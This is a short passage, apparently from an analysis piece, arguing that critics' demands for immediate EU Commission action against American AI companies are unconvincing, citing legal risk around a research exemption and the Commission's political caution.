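The critics' demand for immediate action is less convincing. The Commission sent its first requests within three weeks, and a hasty decision on the research exemption could be overturned in court and weaken every later case. More staff would not settle the political question either. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical risks. Formal proceedings against two of the best-known American AI companies would carry some of the same risks, and the Commission decides whether to open them, whatever the AI Office's engineers find.
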